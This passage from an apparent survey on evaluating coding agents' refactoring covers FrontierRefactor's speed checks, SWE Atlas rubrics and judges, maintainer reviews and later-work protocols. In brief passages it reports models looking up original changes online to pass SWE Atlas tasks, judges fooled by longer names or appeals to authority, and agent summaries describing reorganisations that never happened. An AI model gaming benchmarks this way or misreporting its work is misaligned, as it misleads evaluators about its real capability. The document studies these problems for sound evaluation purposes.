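In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) ask agents to make working code faster without changing its behaviour, partly because speed is much easier to measure than organisation. The benchmark's 60 tasks range from single functions of 18 lines to repositories of 48,000 lines. The agent improves the code in its original language in half of the tasks and rewrites it in Rust or Go in the other half.

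There is no reference patch. The original program supplies the expected outputs, and the agent may redesign anything inside as long as callers get the same results. A submission has to pass three checks in order:

```text
1. It uses only permitted libraries and doesn't interfere with the timing.
2. It gives the same results as the original in every test.
3. speedup > noise threshold, where
   speedup = lowest value of (old running time / new running time)
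             across the test workloads
```

Running times vary even when the code is unchanged, so Wang and colleagues timed each original program against itself. They typically set the speedup needed to pass at about 1.07, or higher if conditions were noisy during the evaluation. Only the lowest speedup across workloads counts, so an agent's version that is 1.9 times as fast on one workload, 1.4 times on another and 1.02 times on a third would fail.

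They also made sure that each task allowed a measurable improvement. If a function takes 10% of a program's running time, removing it would make the program only 1.11 times as fast. They began with 184 candidates and discarded 78 in which the code to be improved took less than half the running time. They then discarded 31 with inconsistent outputs and 15 with unstable timings. Solutions by human experts passed all the checks on every task and were 1.84 times as fast as the originals on average.

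Six models attempted each task three times, for a total of 1,080 runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changed | 306 | 28.3% |
| Same behaviour, slower | 208 | 19.3% |
| Same behaviour, no clear speedup | 237 | 21.9% |
| Same behaviour, clearly faster | 329 | 30.5% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best, with 40.0%. Claude Opus 5 had 34.4% and GPT-6 Astra 30.6%. In 41.2% of all runs, the agent preserved the behaviour but didn't achieve a verified speedup.

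The "slower" row probably overstates how often agents slowed the code down. A speedup has to exceed the noise threshold, but any score below 1 counts as slower, and the score comes from the worst workload. Code that runs as fast as the original would often fall into this row by chance. Some slowdowns were real, though. One agent's version of a C++ image parser took about 30 times as long as the original, and a benchmark that checked only outputs would have accepted it. Users notice speed, so a timing check could be useful even when the aim is better structure.

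#### Choosing what to speed up

This design leaves the agent more to decide than a full specification does, because the agent has to work out which part of the code is slow. Agents were poor at this. When they worked in the original language, they preserved the behaviour in 86.5% of runs but achieved a verified speedup in only 17.8%. GPT-6 Astra measured a hundredfold speedup in its own test of a program that processes YAML, a text format for settings. On the benchmark's workloads, the speedup was 1.146×, just below that run's threshold of 1.157×, because the agent's test had missed the real bottleneck.

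DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash measured more carefully on a C++ sorting program. The original program levelled neighbouring values by moving one unit at a time between them, sometimes 1,000 times for a single pair. The agent's version calculated the final values directly and ran 1.36 times as fast.

Feedback on how fast its code ran also helped GPT-6 Astra, whose success rate on 25 tasks rose from 16% to 40% over three rounds, though some of that gain may have come from the extra attempts.

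Agents succeeded more often when they changed the programming language. They succeeded in 43.1% of those runs, although they preserved the program's behaviour in only 57.0%. Rust and Go usually run much faster than Python or JavaScript, so a translation that preserves behaviour can pass without improving the design. Claude Fable 5 translated one short Python program into Rust in six steps, never timed it, and passed with a speedup of 1.22.

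Wang and colleagues argue that companies rarely risk changing working code for style alone and refactor mainly to save time and computing costs. That is a good reason to measure speed, but it leaves out the cost of programmers' time. The refactoring that moved the duplicated discount rule into `discounted_total` would fail this benchmark, because it adds a function call and makes nothing faster. Copying the rule back into both functions might even make the code slightly faster, but it would restore the duplication. Timing doesn't show whether code is better organised, though faster code can be.

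### Which decisions remain

These benchmarks differ in how much they settle before the agent starts.

| Benchmark | Settled in advance | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench ProMax | The intended result | How to carry it through the code |
| SWE-Refactor | The method and the type of refactoring | Details of the edit |
| SmellBench, targeted | The smell and its location | How to remove it |
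| SmellBench, guided | The smell and its file | Where it is in the file and how to remove it |
| FrontierRefactor | The goal and the required behaviour | What to change and how |

A score on fully specified tasks is the right measure for a user who already knows which refactoring they want. A low score also matters to a user who doesn't know, because an agent that leaves specified changes half finished will probably do the same with ambitious changes of its own.

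A high score is much less useful for predicting what an agent will choose to change. Thillen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 had a large lead on CodeTaste with detailed instructions but almost none with open requests, though all the scores on open requests were too low to leave much room for a lead.

A full specification also gives the agent much of the analysis that an open request would leave it to do. The largest task in SWE-Bench ProMax comes from F'Prime, NASA's flight software, and the human change touched 244 files. According to the task description, a single header file had come to hold basic types, project settings and build switches, so even a small edit to it forced programmers to recompile nearly everything. An agent that reads this still has a lot of editing to do, but it doesn't have to discover what is wrong with the code.

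## Checklists and reviewers

A full specification makes grading easier by allowing only one structure. A *rubric*, which is a checklist of yes-or-no criteria that experts write for each task, can allow several. A grader, usually a model judge, applies each criterion to the finished patch. Tests still check the behaviour, so the rubric only has to cover the structure.

The wording of a rubric's criteria determines how many different structures can pass. Here are three possible criteria for the online shop, whose nine files start in a single folder.

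| Criterion | By feature | By layer | Three random groups | Untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payment files are in a folder called `payment` | Yes | No | No | No |
| The nine files are no longer all in one folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A short phrase says what the files in each folder have in common | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The `payment` criterion accepts only one of the two good layouts. Together, the other criteria accept both and reject the random groups and the untouched folder. But graders may disagree about whether a phrase describes a folder, which can't happen when they only check whether a folder is called `payment`. Designers often have to choose between accepting more good answers and getting graders to agree.

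### How SWE Atlas grades a refactoring

Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, released the refactoring part of *SWE Atlas* in May 2026. This part has 70 tasks from 10 open-source projects, and experts wrote the requests and rubrics.

| Type of task | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 29 | Split long functions or separate jobs that share one piece of code |
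| Interface evolution | 20 | Change how other code uses a module, and update every caller |
| Extraction | 14 | Move duplicated or buried logic into a shared module |
| Relocation | 7 | Move code to a more suitable place |

Each task has 18 tests on average. An agent fails if it breaks a test that used to pass, fails a new test for the requested structure, or edits any test file.

The rubrics average 17.4 criteria per task, in four categories. *Code maintainability* criteria check that the agent made the requested change, and *artifact cleanup* criteria check that it removed the code the change made obsolete. *Negative* criteria describe faults, such as deleting a feature instead of moving it. These three categories are must-haves, and an agent solves a task only if it passes the tests and every must-have criterion. The fourth category, documentation, doesn't affect the score.

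The paper prints one task in full. It comes from k6, a program that tests how much traffic a website can handle. The agent has to move the code that collects and sends data about web requests into a package of its own, so that other parts of k6 can use it. The rubric has 18 criteria:

- One requires files for the new package, and nine require particular functions, methods and types in it.
- Three require the old package to call the new one.
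- Two require the agent to remove particular pieces of old code.
- One requires a longer connection timeout, which is a change in behaviour that the request also asked for.
- Two are negative, and forbid compilation errors and edits to test files.

The nine criteria about functions and types add little, because the tests use most of these elements and would fail without them. The five about calling the new package and removing old code add more, because they catch an agent that builds a new package but leaves the old code in use, which the tests could miss. However, no criterion requires the agent to delete the old implementation that sent the data, so a patch could leave it there unused and still pass.

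### What rubrics catch that tests miss

If SWE Atlas used only tests, every model would pass 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks. Rubrics separate the models much more clearly. According to the *SWE Atlas* leaderboard page, weaker models satisfy all the must-have criteria on less than 35% of tasks and stronger ones on up to 55%, when all use the same minimal harness.

The typical failure is an unfinished refactoring. Agents move logic into a shared module but leave the original in place, or connect the module to only some of the code that should use it. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) also lists edge cases that break when an agent streamlines the code. In another k6 task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to replace two methods with one. It added the new method but left both old ones, along with the variables that only they used.

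Agents do best on relocation, where the four leading configurations in the paper succeeded in 57% to 67% of attempts. This fits the idea that agents struggle most with design, since moving a file mostly requires updating the code that imports it. Scores also rise slightly for patches of more than 571 lines, because many of these are mass renames.

When Scale AI released the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 48.6%. The leaderboard on Scale Labs, the company's benchmark site, is undated but includes models from autumn 2026.

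| Model and harness | Tasks solved, average of three attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 59.1% ± 6.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 56.7% ± 6.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 54.8% ± 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code (May 2026 leader) | 48.6% ± 6.7 |

The order of the top three is uncertain, and the margins of error are probably too small because they count three attempts at each of 70 tasks as 210 separate results. An agent that solves a task once is likely to solve it again. Across all of SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 43% of attempts. If attempts were independent, it would have solved 8% of tasks in all three attempts, but it solved 29%. For a benchmark of 70 tasks, the true margin on a score of 59% is between 6 and 12 points.

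The newer scores may also be inflated if agents looked up the original changes online. Scale revised the test-writing tasks in *SWE Atlas* in July 2026 because models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started doing this. The paper found few such lookups on the refactoring tasks (4 in 210 attempts, all of which failed), but it examined older models.

### Why one missed criterion matters so much

If an agent satisfies each criterion with probability p, independently of the others, it satisfies all n of them with probability pⁿ.

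| Chance of satisfying each criterion | All 12 satisfied | All 17 satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 17% |
| 95% | 54% | 42% |
| 99% | 89% | 84% |

An agent that gets 95% of the details right can therefore fail nearly half of its tasks. Real failures tend to cluster, since an agent that misses a caller will often miss the related imports too. Clustering makes perfect results more common than they are in the table, but an agent that scores 59% may still be producing patches that meet nearly all of their criteria.

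Requiring an agent to meet every criterion is reasonable when a single omission defeats the purpose of the refactoring. If an agent extracts a function but leaves the old copy in use, the project has two versions to maintain. The requirement is less reasonable when the omission is minor. One SWE Atlas task requires the agent to remove four unused imports, and an agent that leaves one behind fails the task, even though a *linter*, a program that searches code for minor faults, could delete that import automatically. Also publishing the average share of criteria met, as SWE Refactor Bench does for tests, would give credit for nearly finished work.

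### How open the tasks are

Rubrics can accept many forms of a refactoring, but most SWE Atlas refactoring tasks don't allow many. In 64% of these tasks, about 45 of the 70, the request includes an explicit interface specification. In the k6 task, the specification gives the file, name and type of eight new elements. The experts have already designed the package, though the agent still has to find and update the affected code.

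A published example from SimpleLogin, an email service, has a more openly worded request. It asks the agent to move the code that deletes a customer's domain out of a controller, which handles web requests, and into "a dedicated utility function", without giving the function's name or location. But the rubric requires a function called `delete_custom_domain` in `app/custom_domain_utils.py`. An agent that named the function `remove_domain` would fail this criterion, and a strict judge could fail it on three more that mention the same name.

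The example may be shortened, and the full request may specify the name and file. If so, the rubric is fair, but the task leaves little for the agent to design. If the request was this brief, the rubric penalises a good refactoring for an arbitrary choice of name or file. Either way, the example doesn't show a rubric that accepts many designs.

The requests also call for "the minimal changes", which discourages agents from reorganising anything else. SWE Atlas is therefore closer to CodeTaste's instructed track than to a request to "improve internal organisation".

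The patches are consistent with this. The paper compares the lines added by successful agents with those added by the human reference, dividing the number of lines they share by the number that appear in either. On refactoring tasks, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. (The paper's scores of about 0.1 for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 are for test-writing tasks.) A third to a half is a lot of overlap for code written independently. Some of it is unavoidable, because two people who move the same function to a new file will add the same lines, and specified names increase the overlap further. Memorisation could also contribute, although an agent that had copied the whole reference would score close to 1.

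### Removing criteria that demand too much

Rubric authors can easily mistake the details of their own solution for requirements. To limit this, three experts independently audited every SWE Atlas task. Scale removed a criterion if at least two of them judged it invalid, ambiguous or so prescriptive that it rejected acceptable solutions.

This audit is a better safeguard than a single reviewer, but a criterion stays on the checklist if only one expert objects, even though one objection can be enough to show that a good alternative exists. Experts who have already read the reference solution may also find it hard to think of a different one. Comparing a sample of the audit's decisions with an outsider's, as Thillen and colleagues did for CodeTaste's filter, would show how well the audit worked.

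The experts also confirmed that a reference solution passes each task's checks, but as in SmellBench, this is little evidence that other good solutions would pass. A more demanding check would be to have a second expert carry out the refactoring from the request alone. If that solution failed the rubric, the designers could decide whether the solution or the criterion was at fault.

Wording can also help. SWE Atlas instructs its judge to treat anything after "such as" as an example. If a criterion requires a shared package "such as `pkg/writers/buffer/`", a package at `pkg/util/bufpool/` also meets it. Adding "such as" to the SimpleLogin criterion would allow any sensible name.

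### Whether the judge applies the criteria correctly

SWE Atlas uses Claude Opus 4.5 as its judge. The judge reads the request, the patch and one criterion, and decides whether the patch does what the criterion describes. Its instructions forbid it from considering whether doing so is good. This is a much narrower job than that of SmellBench's judge, which scores the quality of a repair.

The paper tests the judge in three ways:

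| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with humans | 200 gradings across all three kinds of SWE Atlas task | Kappa 0.88 |
| Agreement between three judge models | 1,306 gradings | Kappa 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Same judge, five repeats | 510 gradings of answers to questions about code | Same verdict every time on 99.2% |

A kappa of 0.88 is very good agreement. The developers in *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs* agreed far less, but they had to judge how good the code was, which is much harder than checking whether a method still exists.

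Only some of the 200 human gradings were of refactorings, and the repeat test used none. The judge's small errors also add up across criteria, as an agent's mistakes do. If 85% of criteria are satisfied, a kappa of 0.88 means the judge and humans disagree on about 3% of them. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of satisfied criteria, independently of each other, a flawless patch with twelve criteria would fail 22% of the time.

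As with the migration audit in SWE Refactor Bench, a judge's agreement with people doesn't show that the criteria are right. A judge can correctly find that nobody has created `delete_custom_domain` even if the checklist shouldn't require it.

### Judges that decide for themselves

Experts have less to put in a checklist when a request is open-ended, so evaluators may want to ask a model whether a patch is good. Most of the evidence on such judges comes from a simpler task, deciding whether a short program is correct.

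*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on correct and faulty versions of more than 700 programs, along with a description of what each program should do. The models often rejected correct programs, especially when they also had to explain and fix any fault. On one collection, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 73% when it also had to explain and repair. In 14% of all wrong rejections that came with an explanation, the model had invented a requirement. Complaints about style or readability were rare.

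These findings suggest that a model judge could favour unnecessary changes because it wrongly flags problems in sound code. But the effect was much smaller when Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models. Farrag also found errors in the original materials. The test code for one collection never ran its checks, and many of the supposedly correct programs were faulty.

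| Correct programs rejected | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, average of five models | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag, newer models, same scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag, corrected labels, with Java programs added | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Newer models therefore seem to be far better judges of correctness, and some of the criticisms originally counted as mistakes were accurate. Unnecessary repairs can still do damage. After Farrag excluded programs that turned out to be faulty, 35 of the 121 changes the models proposed to code that was already correct failed the tests or didn't run.

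The choice of judge also matters. Farrag cites a study in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs and rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, depending on the model.

Neither Jin and Chen nor Farrag tested whether judges prefer longer code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) comes closer, by changing a program's appearance without changing what it does. Longer variable names made judges more likely to call the program correct. The effect began with two extra characters and grew with name length. Adding an appeal to authority could also make a judge accept a faulty program it had previously rejected.

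If judges of structure share this weakness, an agent could raise its score by renaming `total` to `calculated_order_total` everywhere without changing the design. Evaluators could measure the weakness by grading a patch, lengthening its variable names and grading it again.

Judges may also treat human and machine code differently. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that every judge model underestimated the correctness of code written by people, and suggests that such code looks less natural to a language model. A judge with this bias would be a poor choice for comparing an agent's refactoring with a developer's. But newer models may have improved here too, and none of these studies examined the organisation of a large project.

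### What human reviewers reject

People who maintain a project can judge a patch without a checklist. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared this kind of review with automatic tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Its code passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its patches in detail and judged that none was ready to merge.

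Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other quality problems, such as verbose or hard-to-maintain code. METR estimated that a person would take 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The original developers took 1.3 hours on average to do the tasks from scratch, so the patches were still useful. Four patches are too few to estimate how often code that passes its tests is unfit to merge, and missing documentation is weak evidence about structure. The reviewers also didn't maintain either project.

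METR (2026) improved on all of this except the focus on structure. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models from 2024 and 2025 wrote for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR also gave them 47 human patches that the same projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47 human patches, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 80%. To adjust for the maintainers' rejection of human patches, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches are accepted 34% of the time gets a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

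The 68% doesn't directly measure how often two reviewers agree, because a project's standards can change over the years and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. They also rated the human patches as 90% of the way to ready on average, so many of the rejections were probably over details. Still, a benchmark that relied on one maintainer's yes or no would fail about a third of the changes these projects had accepted.

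Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the bug or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. They rejected others for code quality, a more common problem for GPT-5 than for the Claude models. The human fixes were only 17 lines long on average, so these reviews show little about how reliably maintainers would judge a reorganisation of 60 files. Unlike human contributors, the models also had no chance to respond to comments.

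### Comparing two patches without a reference

Reviewers may find it easier to choose between two results than to decide whether one is good enough. In a *blind pairwise comparison*, a reviewer sees two anonymous patches for the same request, in random order, and says which version of the project they would rather maintain. This method requires no reference patch or written criteria.

This suits the shop's two good layouts. Reviewers should be evenly split between them or call them a tie, and should prefer either one to the single folder, even though the single folder's MoJoFM score was no lower than the layered layout's.

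Evaluators can combine many such choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

```text
probability that reviewers prefer A to B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)
```

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, reviewers will prefer A in 75% of comparisons. The strengths are only relative, so the best of several poor patches still comes first.

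Including the original code in the comparisons would show whether reviewers think an agent's patch improved it. If they prefer the patch only half of the time, they don't see it as an improvement overall. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so evaluators would need more comparisons to detect a small preference.

Superficial work is harder to detect, because reviewers may like tidier names. Evaluators could add a second control, a patch that only renames variables and corrects the formatting. If an agent's patch does no better than this one, the agent probably hasn't improved the structure. If the cosmetic patch also beats reorganisations known to be good, the reviewers are responding to appearance.

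Reviewers would also need more than a list of changed lines, where a moved responsibility is harder to see than a renamed variable. It would help to show them the folders and the dependencies between modules before and after the change and, before they choose, to ask them where they would add a feature such as gift vouchers. Evaluators should hide the agent's summary, since it may describe a reorganisation that never took place.

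Model judges could make these comparisons cheaply, but they add their own biases. Farrag cites research by Zheng and colleagues (2023) on judges that favour an answer because of its position, its length or its resemblance to their own writing. Evaluators can correct for position by running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counting only consistent choices. Length is harder to correct for, because a real reorganisation often needs a longer patch.

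Human reviewers will disagree as well. An even split could mean everyone finds two layouts equally good, or half of the reviewers strongly prefer each one. Letting reviewers answer "equally good" would separate these cases, and recording what work they expect to do on the project would help explain strong opposing preferences. But reviewers would still be guessing how easy that work will be.

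## Judging a refactoring by later work

Instead of having reviewers guess how easy future work will be, evaluators could measure it by asking a programmer to add the same feature to the original and refactored versions of the code. The refactoring would count as good if it made the feature easier to add. This test directly applies Fowler's definition of refactoring as making software easier to understand and modify.

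In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested code this way with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application with an AI assistant, and others without one. New participants then extended the results without AI. Whether the first group had used AI made no significant difference to how long the new participants took or to the quality of their code. The experiment dates from late 2024, before coding agents were common, and it wasn't about refactoring, but the same design could compare two structures. Recruiting developers for every refactoring in a benchmark would be very expensive, so evaluators would probably use a coding agent for the later work.

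### The protocol

1. The designers choose a repository and write several later tasks for it, such as new features and bug fixes, each with hidden tests.
2. A first agent gets an open request to improve the code's organisation. It doesn't see the later tasks.
3. The designers check that the refactored program behaves as before, and that it doesn't already pass the tests for the later tasks.
4. A second agent attempts each later task on three versions of the code: the original, the first agent's refactoring and a human developer's refactoring. The model and harness are the same each time, and every attempt starts in a fresh session.
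5. The designers compare how often the second agent succeeds on each version and how much it spends.

File and function names may differ between the three versions, so the hidden tests can use only the program's public interface, and the task descriptions can't include those names.

```text
benefit = success rate on the refactored code
          − success rate on the original code
```

Suppose the second agent solves 50% of the later tasks on the original code, 56% on the first agent's version and 60% on the human's version. The first agent's refactoring then has a benefit of 6 percentage points, and the human's has a benefit of 10. The human's result helps show how large the agent's benefit is, but an agent could beat it with a completely different structure.

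An agent that does nothing has a benefit of zero. So does one that adds empty functions to lower the average complexity, unless those functions make later work harder. Renaming variables has a benefit only if it helps with later work. For the online shop, if half of the later tasks resemble adding gift vouchers and half resemble changing the database, the feature layout and the layered layout should have about the same benefit.

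### The nearest attempt

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a full run of this protocol. The closest is an experiment in which Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026, *Everything but the Software*) had three models build a small Python program for managing cases, one feature at a time. After ten features, each model received a change request it hadn't seen before.

The experiment tested three models under five conditions, with 21 runs per model in each condition, or 315 runs in all. In one condition, the agent had an extra session after every feature to clean up the code, add tests and write a short design note. In another, it used that session to write a review without editing anything. The table shows how many runs completed the change request without breaking earlier features.

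| Condition | Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT 6.1 Sol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 21 | 6 | 19 | 46 of 63 |
| Clean-up after each feature | 21 | 8 | 17 | 46 of 63 |
| Written review after each feature | 21 | 16 | 17 | 54 of 63 |

The outcome of one GPT run is unknown in each of the last two rows. The clean-up sessions were meant to remove all linter warnings. Sonnet's programs kept a few, but they had about 92% fewer than without clean-up. No function had a cyclomatic complexity above 10 at the end of any of those 63 runs. But with clean-up, the change request was no more likely to succeed and not consistently cheaper, and building the ten features cost about twice as much.

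Most of Gemini's failures came from a read-only view that was supposed to refuse every change. The agents had blocked only the existing methods for making changes, so the view allowed the new methods that came with the change request. A view that refused everything by default would have blocked those too. The later task exposed this design weakness, which complexity and duplication scores don't measure.

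The equal totals are only weak evidence that cleaning up is useless. With 63 runs in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is more than ten points. The study also tested only one change request on one small program, and a program of that size may not need much organising. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin had no human refactoring for comparison and used the same model for the clean-up and the later work. They also acknowledge that their clean-up condition mixes refactoring with tests and notes.

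### Cleaner code with the same pass rate

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) kept the agent and the later task fixed and varied only the code. They built six *minimal pairs*, each with two versions of a repository that had the same behaviour and architecture. Agents made three of the pairs by degrading clean code, which involved duplicating logic, merging helper functions into their callers and adding dead code, and the other three by cleaning up messier code. The researchers counted code as cleaner if it broke fewer rules in SonarQube, a static analyser made by SonarSource, where they both work.

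They wrote 33 tasks and ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 ten times on each version, for 660 trials.

| Measure | Cleaner version compared with messier version |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests passed | 91.3%, compared with 92.1% |
| Input tokens | 7.1% fewer |
| Output tokens | 8.5% fewer |
| Returns to files already read and edited | 34% fewer |
| Different files read | 3.2% more |

The agent already passed more than 90% of the tests on the messier code, so its pass rate had little room to improve. In the cleaner code, it returned less often to files it had already edited. This is the most reliable result, since it appeared in all six pairs, and it suggests that the agent was more confident in its edits there.

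The saving in tokens is less certain. Of the 27 tasks in places where the two versions differed, 16 used fewer input tokens on the cleaner code and 11 used more, with differences from −47% to +44%. Running each task ten times reduces the noise between runs but not the variation between tasks. Based on that variation, the margin of error on the average saving is roughly nine percentage points, which is more than the saving. The other six tasks were controls in code that was identical in both versions, and they used 3.8% more input tokens on the "cleaner" side.

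Two of the tasks show how a refactoring can affect later work. In BCEL, a Java library, two functions of several hundred lines each handled every kind of instruction. The clean-up replaced each with a short function that passes the work to about ten named helpers. An agent adding a feature could then search for the right helper by name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens than on the original code. In Genie, a system for running data jobs, the clean-up extracted helpers around the code that launches jobs but left the central logic unchanged. On one task there, the agent used 8% more input tokens with the cleaner version. Trivedi and Schmitt attribute this to the extra methods the agent had to read, though 8% on one task could easily be noise.

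Because both versions in each pair had the same architecture, the experiment says little about reorganisations such as splitting Mockito's flat package into five.

### Building on an agent's own changes

Two larger studies compare later work on agent-written and human-written code. Both use the central step of the protocol, in which the same agent does the same later task on different versions of the code, though neither is about refactoring.

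*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents *SWE-Maintain*, which uses 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode is a sequence of three changes that developers made. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

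The agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they worked on their own code. At the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, it was 1.8 points higher, so the later drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Much of the loss comes from *inherited test failures*. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's code failed tests for earlier tasks before the new task began. The table shows the difference in success between the agent's code and the developers', in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

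| State of the agent's own code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Passes earlier tests, new task not yet solved | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

In one example, an agent had to make a program read code changes from text. Its code dropped the line endings when splitting the text into lines, and it failed the hidden tests. In the next task, the agent found the faulty line, reused it, and failed again. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developer's version of the code.

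Pan and colleagues conclude that agents' code is as good a starting point as the developers' once it passes the earlier tests, but the data supports a slightly weaker claim. On the new task alone, the interval still includes a disadvantage of 3.8 points for the agents' code. The 619 pairs are also easier than the rest because the agent had already done well on them. The typical developer change edited 17 lines in a project of about 1,700, so the two versions could not differ much in structure.

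*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a gap between agent and human code, even when the agent code passed its tests. The paper's framework, *CodeThread*, takes a task from an existing benchmark and empties the functions that the task will change. An agent rewrites those functions from a description. If the result passes all the existing tests, an agent then attempts the original task on both the rewritten code and the human code.

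Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 points. Over the 406 tasks that all four models could attempt, the average drop was about 5.5 points. The drop was largest, at 8.2 points, when the later task was also a refactoring, though only 70 tasks were refactorings. Each condition ran once, and some combinations had very few tasks.

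Patel and colleagues then looked at the cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded. Four common measures of the inherited code, including cyclomatic complexity and number of lines, did not predict which attempt it was. But the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.8 times as high when the agent's version changed how the code checked its input or handled errors. For example, the agent's code might return an empty value where the human code raises an error. Existing tests rarely cover such cases, but later code may depend on them. A model judge could trace the failed test to such a change in about a fifth of the failures it examined, so these changes explain only part of the gap.

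The two results are therefore more similar than they first appear. In both, some of the harm to later work comes from code that behaves differently from the human version, whether or not a test detected the difference. This makes the protocol's third step important. If a refactoring changes how the program handles errors without failing a test, that change may cause the second agent to fail, and the designers could mistake a broken refactoring for a badly organised one.

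### Programs that grow with their requirements

Poor code structure may do most of its damage over many changes. Thillen and colleagues describe a project in which agents made quick progress on a web browser, then stalled because they could not extend the code they had written.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) studies this with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets new requirements and has to extend its own program. In one problem, it builds a code search tool for Python, then has to add other languages and new kinds of search. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the structure it later has to extend.

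The benchmark tracks two measures of quality:

```text
mass of a function = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

structural erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10
                     / mass of all functions

verbosity          = lines that are duplicated or match a wasteful pattern
                     / all lines
```

Suppose the shop's program has one order-handling function with a complexity of 12 and 64 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √64 = 96 and the others have 12 each, so erosion is 96/144, or 67%. If an agent splits the large function into pieces with complexities of 5, 5 and 4, erosion falls to zero, even if it cuts at arbitrary points.

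None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. Compared with 473 open-source Python projects, the agents' programs were on average 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. This comparison is loose because the open-source projects include large, long-maintained frameworks, while the agents' programs are all new.

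Success also fell at later checkpoints, but this doesn't show that erosion caused the failures, because later requirements may be harder. Pan and colleagues point out that, for such sequences in general, separating the two explanations requires running the same later task on code with a different history.

Orlanski and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of structure by prompting GPT-5.5 either to avoid a list of wasteful habits or to write a plan before coding.

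| Prompt for GPT-5.5 | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| Avoid wasteful habits | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| Plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

Both measures improved a lot, but the agent passed fewer checkpoints (9.2%, down from 14.8%). The difference is only 11 checkpoints, and the first row is the best of the model's runs with that prompt, so the new prompts may not have done any harm. But there is no sign that they made later work succeed more often.

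*SWE-CI* (2026) gives later rounds of changes more weight in its score. Suppose one agent scores 90, 70 and 50 over three rounds, and another scores 60, 70 and 80. Both average 70. If each round counts twice as much as the one before, the first agent gets 61 and the second gets 74. This weighting favours code that remains easy to change, but it also gives the most weight to the rounds where early mistakes have had the most time to accumulate.

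### Choosing the later tasks

The protocol ranks refactorings correctly only if the later tasks resemble the work the project will need. For the shop, the mix of feature and database tasks would determine which layout ranks higher. Designers could report results separately for each kind of task, so that readers can weight them to suit their own projects.

Trivedi and Schmitt deliberately placed most of their tasks where the two versions differed most. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for finding out whether cleanliness matters at all, but it will exaggerate the effect, because an ordinary month of work would include many tasks in code that the refactoring didn't change.

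Tasks drawn from the project's own history after the refactoring are realistic, but they favor the human version because developers wrote that history on top of it. In one case from SWE-Maintain, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developer defined `xrange` once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only where the task required. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Developers later added code that used `xrange` again, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version.

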